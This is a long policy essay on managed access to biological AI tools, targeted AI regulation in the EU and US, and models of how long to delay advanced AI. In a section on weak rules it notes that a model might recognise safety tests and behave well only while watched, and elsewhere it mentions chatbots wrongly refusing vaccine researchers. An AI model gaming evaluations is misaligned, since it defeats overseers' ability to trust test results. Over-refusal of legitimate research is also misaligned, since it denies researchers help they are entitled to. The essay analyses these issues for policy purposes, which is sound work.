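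Several groups have worked out how managed access could operate in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data used to train AI models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, covers the tools themselves. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the identity checks that banks make on their customers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which Carter and Olsen describe in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*.

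| Proposal | What it restricts | Whom it checks | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Data Levels | New data on viruses, most strictly on how they spread, cause disease and evade immunity | People who want the data | Data providers, under rules from a new government board |
| NTI framework | AI tools that people could misuse | People who want to use or download a tool | The developer or a hosting platform |
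| Identity checks | Biological AI tools that run on a host's computers | Scientists and their institutions | The institution checks the scientist, and the host checks the institution |
| CEPI's engine | Higher-risk data and tools on the platform | Users of the platform | CEPI and its partners |

Most biological data would be at level 0 of the Biosecurity Data Levels and stay open. Level 1 covers general data on viral genomes and proteins, and the provider would control access and log who used the data. Level 2 covers traits such as the range of animals a virus can infect, and users would have to prove their identity. Level 3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or medicines, and users would need approval for their specific use. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, and users would have to pass screening first. At levels 3 and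 4, scientists would run their code on a secure system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave it.

There is some evidence that withholding training data works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the viruses that infect humans, and the model then did badly on tasks involving those viruses. It improved when other researchers trained it further on human viruses. Leaving out dangerous data therefore achieves little if anyone can download the data and add them back. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a proposal to control such data, but it covers only new data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web.

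Bloomfield and colleagues try to avoid the burdens that American pathogen laws put on research after 2001. They note that US government committees can take months to consider a request for human genetic data. They want a guaranteed deadline for each decision and an appeal to an independent body. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

The NTI framework has four levels of risk, and its checks are one step lighter for using a tool on a host's computers than for downloading it. A host can watch how people use the tool and cut them off, whereas someone who downloads it can remove its safeguards and pass it on. A person must provide their identity and affiliation to use a medium-risk tool through a host, and must also give a reason to download it. A scientist who wants to download the riskiest tools needs a specific project, which the developer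 might verify from grant documents.

Under the identity-check proposal, a scientist applies through a university, hospital or company, which vouches for the person and the purpose. The host accepts applications only from institutions it trusts, then compares what the scientist does with the stated purpose. For example, a scientist working on an influenza vaccine could generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, but the same sequences would prompt an investigation if the scientist had claimed to study an unrelated subject.

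CEPI's engine is only beginning technical development. It would help with everything from outbreak surveillance to vaccine design and applications to regulators. Carter, who also co-wrote the NTI framework, and Olsen want checks that get stricter as the risk rises, under criteria that CEPI sets in advance.

### An outbreak near a laboratory without credentials

Suppose an unknown virus starts killing people in a poor country. The nearest laboratory has five scientists, few publications, no biosafety committee and only personal email addresses. The scientists need AI help within three days to design a test and choose a vaccine target.

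The NTI framework could handle this fairly well if the host's staff used their judgement. The scientists could get hosted access to a medium-risk tool by giving a reasonable explanation of who they are, and to a high-risk one after a video call. Hosted access would also spare them the cost of powerful computers. But Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Many academic developers also lack the staff to vet users.

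The identity-check proposal does worst. The laboratory is not on the host's list, so a trusted institution would have to sponsor it. The sponsor would be answerable for strangers and could lose its own standing if they misused the tool, so it would have good reason to refuse. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but here it would mostly mean that nobody knows the laboratory. They also let each host decide review times and appeals.

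The data levels have an exception for outbreaks, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) explains why the exception would be hard to use early in an outbreak. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

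A cautious panel may also hesitate to use the exception, because lifting a restriction releases the data to everyone permanently. Temporary access for named laboratories near the outbreak would be easier to approve. Because there is little data on a new virus in its first week, the scientists may need data on its relatives, which the exception doesn't clearly cover.

CEPI has at least planned for this problem. In March 2026 it held a workshop in Nairobi with the WHO's African office, where participants said that decisions about whom to trust should depend on context, under representative and transparent governance. But CEPI also plans to rely on legal agreements with users, which a new laboratory might not complete in three days.

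All of these schemes would work better if someone checked laboratories before an outbreak. A health ministry could put its laboratories forward in advance, so that in an emergency the host would only have to confirm that a caller worked at one of them. Otherwise, the five scientists would probably turn to an open model, as the Nigerian scientist turned to DeepSeek. An open model may be enough for general advice, which many models can give, but it can't replace restricted data that exist in only one place.

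### Most biological tools have no safeguards

A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 3.2 percent of 1,196 models, most of them newer. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Only 1.4 percent of the specialised biological models had any safeguards.

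These figures are less alarming than they look, because many of the tools do things like predicting how a drug binds to a protein and may not need safeguards. Chan and colleagues cite a more worrying analysis that assessed 57 leading tools in detail. Of the tools it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent, or about 8 out of 13, were fully open source. The NTI framework would allow full open-source release only for tools in the lowest risk level.

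The existing restrictions are therefore too strict for some systems and too weak for others. A chatbot may refuse a vaccine researcher's question about a virus, while more specialised tools for studying viruses are free to download. Companies chose the chatbot safeguards that stopped the Nigerian scientist, and most specialised tools have no restrictions at all, so there is little sign so far that AI laws are keeping either kind of tool from vaccine researchers.

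### How biology differs from cyber defence

A software company can often send a fix to all its users within days of finding a flaw. In biology, the goal is to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), and health workers then have to vaccinate people one at a time. Deaths in a pandemic are also irreversible, while the victims of a cyberattack can often restore their files from a backup and change their passwords.

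Early access to AI models also helps defenders less in biology than in cyber defence. Defenders with a hacking model can repair flaws before attackers can use one, but vaccine designers with a model of immune escape can't vaccinate everyone against every virus that somebody might make. It therefore makes sense to accept more wrongful refusals in biology.

A biological design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, whereas code from a hacking model can do damage as soon as it runs. To make the design, an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill, and a company that sells DNA can refuse the order. The stronger these barriers are, the more borderline questions a developer can safely let a model answer. But Chan and colleagues warn that AI can produce sequences unlike any known threat, which existing methods of screening DNA orders may miss.

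AI also speeds up only part of the work on a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the genome's publication, without modern chatbots, and testing and manufacturing took most of the following eleven months. A safeguard that delayed the design by a week would have lengthened the whole process by about 2 percent, though even a week's delay can lead to many deaths in a fast-growing outbreak. A safeguard could set back a small laboratory much more if nobody there has designed a vaccine before, because the AI would be doing the work of an expert the laboratory lacks.

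## Whether targeted regulation can spare protective uses

A legislator who read the evidence from biology would probably want to let chatbots answer more questions about vaccines, but put some checks on the specialised tools that anyone can download. Supporters of targeted regulation think most over-blocking comes from badly drafted rules, so when a rule stops a vaccine researcher, they want to aim it better rather than remove it.

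Supporters of targeted regulation claim that for any broad rule that blocks a needed tool, lawmakers could have written a narrower one that removes about as much risk and blocks much less. In the inequality that compares the two risks, b would fall and R would hardly change. The claim is about what lawmakers could write, so examples of badly written laws don't refute it. A well-written model law doesn't prove it unless a legislature would pass that law and officials would apply it as written.

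Critics of regulation sometimes favour targeting without calling it that. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* warns that heavy requirements would "chill the development of the very AI tools that could combat misuse". It recommends relying on existing law, so that courts would punish someone who used a chatbot for fraud like any other fraudster. This approach is very narrow because it applies only after somebody has done harm. It would spare almost every protective tool, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe after which nobody could be prosecuted.

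### Six ways to aim a rule

A ban on "dangerous AI" would be too vague to follow, so lawmakers have to base their rules on a proxy that can be measured or checked. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses "misspecification", in which the proxy fails to match the rule's purpose. A misspecified rule can block harmless uses of AI or miss dangerous ones.

| What the rule targets | Example | What it spares | What it misses |
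|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models that can help someone make a biological weapon | Models that tests show to be harmless | Dangers that nobody has tested for |
| Computing power used in training | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Small models, including most scientific tools | Small models that are dangerous anyway |
| Size of developer | Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Universities and start-ups | Small groups with a dangerous specialised tool |
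| Use | AI that sorts emergency calls | Every use not on the list | Dangers that arise in training, or from theft |
| User | Access only for vetted security teams | Defenders who pass the check | Insiders and impostors |
| Time | Restrictions for six months after release | Every use after the deadline | Dangers that outlast it |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, and California legislators used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why computing power is a poor proxy. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, so their ability depended partly on how much computing power people used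 to run them.

The threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price halves every year, it will cost about $3 million in five years, and a rule meant for a handful of giant companies will also cover university laboratories. To address this, the bill's sponsors added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that targeting dangerous capabilities directly would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the rules into force. A law could require every developer to test for these capabilities, but without a threshold, that requirement would apply even to students working on laptops.

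Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that target large developers, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a rule would leave nearly all academic vaccine research alone, and for the same reason would miss a university group that published a powerful model of immune escape. They don't offer their proposal as the only kind of AI regulation, and it excludes narrow systems. The Biosecurity Data Levels, which restrict new data on the most dangerous traits of viruses, would cover some of that gap.

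Rules about uses can be the broadest kind, even though they sound the least intrusive. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on people's access to jobs, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. On the same reading, a hospital group that used AI to decide who should get a scarce vaccine first would have needed them too.

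Rules that treat users differently work only if someone can tell the users apart. In a 2023 CSIS publication, Michael Frank suggested that export controls should bar entities from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from using American language models. The June 2026 export-control order failed to separate users this way because Anthropic couldn't quickly check their nationality.

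Lawmakers can also combine these targets by regulating only models that both exceed a computing threshold and come from rich companies. This spares more protective work than either condition alone, but it also misses a larger number of dangerous systems.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists these uses, including exam marking, credit scoring and border control, which have little to do with existential risk. But two entries cover tools people would want in a catastrophe. One is AI that classifies emergency calls, decides which ambulance to send first or triages emergency patients. The other is AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

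EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* points out that these systems are legal as long as they meet the requirements. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs, let people oversee it and show that it is accurate and secure. The provider of an emergency-call system assesses its own compliance, whereas the American COVID-19 tests had to wait for an official's approval. The paperwork could still take a new supplier months.

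The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include vaccine design. Searching software for flaws is generally not on the list either, because under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. The final version partly addresses Frank's complaint that the draft would do little about existential risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model.

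The high-risk duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

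Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This spares existing tools but could discourage people from improving them. Suppose a private ambulance company has used the same triage system since 2026, and a new disease with unfamiliar symptoms appears in 2029. If retraining the system counts as a significant change, the company must complete the full assessment before using the improved version, but can keep using the outdated one without it.

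Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* explains which kinds of AI fall outside the Act. One exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a university's model for choosing vaccine targets. Research on any AI product before its release is also exempt, except for tests in real-world conditions. A general chatbot stays within the Act even when a scientist uses it for research, but most of the duties fall on the chatbot's developer rather than the scientist.

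The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" could cause problems in a disaster. If an army sent its software for sorting wounded soldiers to a city after an earthquake, the software would be doing humanitarian work and would come under the Act, even though the army needed no assessment to use it the day before. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security and public security are hard to tell apart, so the boundary with ordinary policing is also unclear.

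The European Commission's *Recital 130* acknowledges that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety. Article 46 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 46*), therefore lets a national authority permit the use of a high-risk system for a limited period before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system at once and ask for permission during or after its use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

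Suppose that in 2028 an unknown disease is spreading and a city wants a new AI system to sort emergency calls within three days. If a civil protection authority runs the call centre, it can start using the system on the first day. A private ambulance company needs approval first, and Article 46 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for the regulator's decision. The regulator may approve the system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, which is what the unfinished assessment is supposed to determine. A cautious official could therefore take as long as the FDA did with COVID-19 tests in February 2020. A 48-hour deadline, with provisional approval if the regulator misses it, would fix most of this problem.

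Article 46 doesn't cover an AI system that counts as a medical device under EU law. Only the emergency exceptions in medical-device law apply to such a system, so a developer needs to know in advance which regime covers its product.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or an AI that escapes its developer's control. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

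These large companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

The law's requirements wouldn't delay a tool needed within days. A company can publish its report and release the model on the same morning, and the law doesn't cover a university vaccine laboratory. Complying could take up some of a safety team's time, but the leading companies published similar plans before the law required them.

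New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legal disputes over what counted as unreasonable could have delayed a useful model. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Without the ban, the act is very unlikely to block a protective tool, but it also no longer has any provision that could directly stop the release of a dangerous model.

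### Pre-release review in the United States

The federal system is harder to describe because the government hasn't published it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. Just Security noted at the time that the order expressly created no licensing requirement, and that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without statutory authority. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic.

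On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It opened the model to everyone only after officials approved the wider release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this licensing in practice. OpenAI said the arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

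The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. The tests that decide which models are covered will be classified, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some of the technical detail should stay classified. It suggests adding a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

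Of the rules described here, this one is most likely to delay a tool needed within days. The public waited 12 days for GPT-5.6. If cases of a disease double every three days, an outbreak grows 16-fold in 12 days and about 1,000-fold during a 30-day review. The delay matters only if the new model is much better for the task than models already on sale, which the review doesn't affect. A vaccine institute could also get early access as a trusted partner. But the government has published no emergency procedure, so a laboratory that urgently needed an unreleased model wouldn't know whom to contact.

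| Rule | Is permission needed before release? | Likely effect on a tool needed within three days |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No for emergency-call systems; often yes for medical devices | None before December 2027, then a possible delay for users outside civil protection and the police |
| SB 53 | No | Almost none |
| RAISE Act | No | Almost none once in force |
| US pre-release review | In practice, yes | Possibly weeks, but only for a new leading model |

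### Banning superintelligence and keeping the tools

Some campaigners want a very strict, very narrow rule. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the preamble, the institute welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity.

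Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the institute, had suggested where to draw such a line in his essay *Keep the Future Human* earlier that year. He is most worried about systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "tool AI", which developers could keep improving under lighter rules.

A ban on superintelligence would spare the AI models used in vaccine design. A model that predicts a protein's shape, or which mutations will help a virus evade immunity, can be excellent at that one task without being able to plan a project or write an email. But the ban would also leave the same model available to someone designing a weapon. It would do nothing directly about engineered pandemics, so the rules on dangerous data and tools would still be necessary.

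Finding software flaws is a harder test of targeted regulation. A model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the mistake is, write a program to check, run it, and try again if the guess was wrong. It needs to understand many programming languages and work for hours without help. That takes a good deal of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Narrower tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, are useful, but they don't combine several minor bugs into a serious attack the way Mythos Preview can.

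A ban that covered only superintelligence would still allow today's flaw-finding models, but it might block their successors, so defenders could lose future improvements. Freezing the technology would still help defenders if it was frozen for attackers too. Suppose the best permitted model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, and its maintainers fix 50 a month. After 20 months, if they have added no new flaws, an attacker with the same model would find nothing. But if a government secretly trained a better model, it could find flaws that no permitted model could find.

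It is also hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents will outcompete tools because agents can gather information and learn from the results of their own actions. A user can turn a model that only gives advice into a simple agent by writing a short program that carries out the advice and reports back. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that AI systems' capabilities increasingly come from the software around the model. A regulator would have to examine the whole system, including parts that users add later.

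Automated safety research is the protective use hardest to separate from what Aguirre wants to ban, because an AI that can run a safety project from beginning to end is close to the kind of system the ban targets. Much of the possible benefit from protective AI would come from this research. An effective ban would make the research less urgent, but if some countries ignored the ban, the others would have less help from AI when someone built the dangerous system.

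### When one capability does both jobs

Critics of targeted regulation are right that a law can't separate a dangerous capability from a protective one when they are the same capability. But it can still distinguish between the circumstances in which people use that capability.

In July 2026, the EU adopted a targeted ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. According to the text, the ban shouldn't stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. It covers systems intended to make the banned images, and systems where this abuse is foreseeable and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Medical uses such as mammograms remain legal. The drafting works because consent separates lawful images from abusive ones, and consent can be requested and recorded.

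A company can give a security tester written permission to attack its network, and a law could require an AI service to see that permission before helping with a live attack. This would be little use for open-source software, which anybody may legitimately inspect. Vaccine design has no equivalent, because a virus has no owner who can consent to the research. The law has to rely on checking the scientist instead, which is slow when the provider doesn't know them and impossible once someone has published the model's weights.

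A rule that assesses models one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a very capable agent that lacks secret data on biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Each might pass a test on its own, but a person with access to both could have the agent use information from the weaker model.

### Rules that widen and exemptions that people abuse

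The American review is an example of a light rule that became heavier. On 26 June, 24 days after the order, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as pre-approval in all but name. The complaint comes from both the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the wider pattern as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

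But officials bypassed the narrow wording rather than broadening it. They used an old and much broader power over exports, which they would have had even if the president had signed nothing in June. A narrow statute that said how the government may restrict a model, and for how long, might have limited them better than having no AI law did. The Center for American Progress recommends that Congress pass a similar law, allowing temporary restrictions on a model with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to overrule the president.

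AI rules have also been narrowed or delayed. The RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases. The EU's Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI and changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for convenience or efficiency. Legislators seem to respond to whichever pressure is strongest at the time, and a frightening incident could lead them to tighten the rules. An expiry date gives some protection against rules that are too loose or too strict, because legislators have to reconsider them when they expire.

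People can also abuse exemptions. A company might call an internal system "research" while using it to run the business. Article 46 sets no maximum length for a "limited period", so a government could let a badly tested system stay in use for years. In the United States, the Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly name one political party as a trusted partner and refuse the other. This is hypothetical, but with an unpublished framework, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had happened.

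Checks on an exemption make abuse less likely but slow down its use, as when a hospital needs three signatures before it can switch on an emergency tool. Article 46 has a sensible compromise for civil protection authorities, which can act first and justify their actions afterwards. Lawmakers could extend this to hospitals and public laboratories that they have vetted in advance, and publish each use of the exemption within a few weeks. However, a tool that could itself cause a catastrophe has to be vetted before its first use.

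### Rules too weak to prevent a catastrophe

People who are very worried about AI complain instead that SB 53 is too weak. It spares nearly every useful application, but a developer could comply with it and still lose control of a model. The company writes its own safety plan, and the law doesn't limit how much risk the plan can allow. Safety tests may not help enough either, since a model capable of causing a catastrophe may also be able to recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

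One reply is that weak rules give people information that governments can use to justify strong ones. In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Daniel Kokotajlo opposed a general increase in AI regulation and wanted targeted rules. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. That would make a secret AGI project much harder to run, but it would lower the risk only if someone acted on the reports in time.

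The strongest measure Kokotajlo proposed was a single AGI project under the United Nations, in which member countries would vote on every major training run. Kokotajlo would also have been happy with a pause, and saw one advantage in it over more nuanced rules, which are "more complicated and easily corrupted". A large company can lobby for an exception in a long statute more easily than it can argue that a pause on all frontier training doesn't apply to it. This is a real drawback of targeted regulation, because a company's lawyers can look for a loophole in every distinction that spares a vaccine laboratory.

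Another commenter objected that rules strong enough to satisfy the most worried people might themselves cause an existential catastrophe, through totalitarianism or because governments proved worse than companies at making AI safe. If so, a weak rule could be safer even though it prevents less.

The made-up broad rule removes 0.5 percentage points of risk from AI but adds 0.2 points by blocking a protective tool, for a net benefit of 0.3 points. If a targeted version cuts the chance of blocking the tool from one half to one tenth, the added risk falls to 0.04 points. The targeted rule is then better if it removes more than 0.34 points of risk from AI, which is 68 percent of what the broad rule removes. If it removes 0.4 points, its net benefit is 0.36 points. If its exceptions let so much through that it removes only 0.3 points, its net benefit is 0.26 points, less than the broad rule's.

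For someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to escape human control, SB 53 probably offers much less protection than a well-enforced pause. For someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI, vetting users and screening DNA orders might keep most of the protective effect while blocking few scientists. Good drafting matters in both cases, but it can't settle a disagreement about where the danger comes from.

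## How long a delay is worth

People who agree about where the danger comes from can still disagree about how long to wait. The argument's fourth premise is that the risk a rule adds exceeds the risk it removes. If the rule delays advanced AI, both risks depend on how long the delay lasts and what people do during it.

Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources that persist while advanced AI is delayed, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Transition risk is the one-off chance that introducing advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Bostrom calls these "state risk" and "step risk". Each year of delay exposes humanity to another year of background risk, but it also gives researchers another year to reduce the transition risk.

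### A formula for waiting

Binder published a minimalist model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises before building more elaborate ones. Let h be the background risk per year, r0 the transition risk if developers launched advanced AI today, and g the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk. After a delay of T years, the transition risk is

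r(T) = r0 × e^(−gT)

Humanity has to survive T years of background risk and then the launch, so its chance of coming through is

e^(−hT) × (1 − r(T))

The model assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, because a safe superintelligence would deal with the remaining dangers.

To find the best launch date, compare what humanity gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. Over a year, safety research lowers the transition risk by about g × r. The background risk costs about h × (1 − r), because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The gain and the loss are equal when g × r = h × (1 − r), which rearranges to

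r = h / (g + h)

So humanity should wait until the transition risk has fallen to h / (g + h) and then launch. If the risk is already lower, waiting only makes things worse.

Suppose the transition risk today is 10 percent, safety research reduces it at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting the first year is well worth it, because it removes about one percentage point of transition risk and adds only about a tenth of a point of background risk. After 23 years the transition risk is down to about 1 percent, and another year would remove only about a tenth of a point, which no longer outweighs the added background risk. Launching then gives a 96.7 percent chance of survival, compared with 90 percent for launching immediately.

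The numbers are invented, though 0.1 percent is close to the roughly 0.07 percent a year that Ord's 2020 estimates imply for all risks except AI. The rate of safety progress is much harder to guess. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a similar condition in a newer model and says nobody knows how productive safety research is.

### How a rule changes the numbers

A law that delays advanced AI can also change h and g. If it leaves protective tools legal, people can use them during the delay to lower the background risk. If it restricts safety researchers as well as everyone else, the transition risk falls more slowly.

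| What happens during the delay | Background risk (h) | Safety progress (g) | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.1% | 10% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| Protective tools halve the background risk | 0.05% | 10% | 30 years | 98.0% |
| The rule slows safety work | 0.1% | 2% | 37 years | 91.8% |
| Protective tools help, but the rule slows safety work | 0.05% | 2% | 71 years | 94.2% |
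| The background risk doubles and the rule slows safety work | 0.2% | 2% | 5 years | 90.0% |

Exempting protective tools makes the delay safer and a longer delay worthwhile, but most of the benefit comes from the lower background risk itself. Waiting 23 years instead of 30 would still give a 97.9 percent chance.

A rule that slows safety work does much more damage. The delay then raises the chance of survival by only 1.8 percentage points instead of 6.7, so the rule removes about three-quarters of the delay's value. It also lengthens the best delay to 37 years, so people would have to maintain a longer pause for a smaller benefit.

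In the last row, the over-broad rule blocks tools that would have kept the background risk from doubling and also hampers safety research, so there is almost nothing to gain from waiting. If legislators had fixed the delay at 23 years, the chance of surviving would be 89.5 percent, slightly worse than launching at once. The argument's strong conclusion, that regulation raises existential risk on balance, would then be true.

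That result depends on two large effects, however. The rule has to double the background risk and cut safety progress by four-fifths. If it only doubled the background risk, the best wait would be 16 years and the chance of survival would be 94.9 percent. In the documented cases from cyber defence and biology, most people who lost an AI tool found another, so a rule that blocked such tools would probably change the background risk by much less than a factor of two.

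A large fall in safety progress is easier to imagine. Safety researchers need access to capable models, and the export-control order of June 2026 briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models. A long ban on training such models might leave researchers with only older systems to study. An exemption for safety research therefore matters most in this model of delay, but it is also one of the hardest to write.

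### When the background risk changes

The model treats the background risk as constant, but other dangerous technologies could arrive during a long delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that inventions such as advanced nanotechnology also have transition risks, which are generally much larger than the risk of remaining in the present state. Delaying AI for a year might still be a good idea, because AI probably has the highest transition risk of all, but a delay of hundreds of years probably would not be unless governments also held back the other technologies. This is Bostrom's old point about the order in which inventions arrive, and it makes very long delays look worse than the formula suggests.

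Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the yearly risk depend on how advanced technology is. Humanity's total risk is then a sum over all the levels of technology it passes through:

total risk X = sum of (yearly risk at a level × years spent at that level)

chance of long-term survival = e^(−X)

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year until it has the technology to make itself safe. If developing that technology takes 100 years, the chance of survival is 82 percent. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance is 90 percent. People living through the faster progress might be alarmed by how quickly the yearly risk climbs, but the total risk would still be lower.

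Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because the yearly risk then never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. That year may have been safer than 2024, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If the world kept repeating the century, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

They also give a reason to expect technology to become safer eventually. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk could therefore rise and then fall as technology improves, even if every new invention is dangerous in itself.

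The result is about speeding up all technology together, so it is not a case against slowing AI specifically. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A rule that slowed the most dangerous AI without restricting safety research or pathogen monitoring would do the reverse, and could lower the total risk.

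The paper's main result also concerns the danger of being at a certain level of technology, while much of the worry about AI concerns the danger of getting there. If a risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever someone does it, doing it sooner doesn't change the total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from a newer version of the paper about experiments that are more dangerous when people rush them. In that case, faster growth raises the transition risk. A race between AI companies could easily be like this, because each company has less time to learn from one model before it trains the next.

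In that newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This counts against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI companies are moving too slowly, since the safest rate could be well below the current one.

A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the argument, objects that it may fail if peak risk is very high, as it could be with AGI. In the basic model the height of the peak doesn't matter, because crossing it faster always reduces the time spent at it. The objection is much stronger if the transition itself causes the peak. The comment also suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate, which would lower the peak instead of crossing it faster. This is closer to what most people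 who work on existential risk are trying to do.

### Whose lives count

The calculations above count only whether humanity survives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered another possible loss from delay. With very advanced technology, the reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy people, so each year of delay means many possible people never live. A utilitarian who weighs possible people the same as existing ones might conclude that humanity should hurry.

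Bostrom concluded the opposite, that such a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. Delaying it by one year loses a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about a hundredth. That gain would be worth a delay of up to ten million years if waiting were safe. But waiting carries background risk, which limits the delay long before the lost time matters, so the formula above is a good guide.

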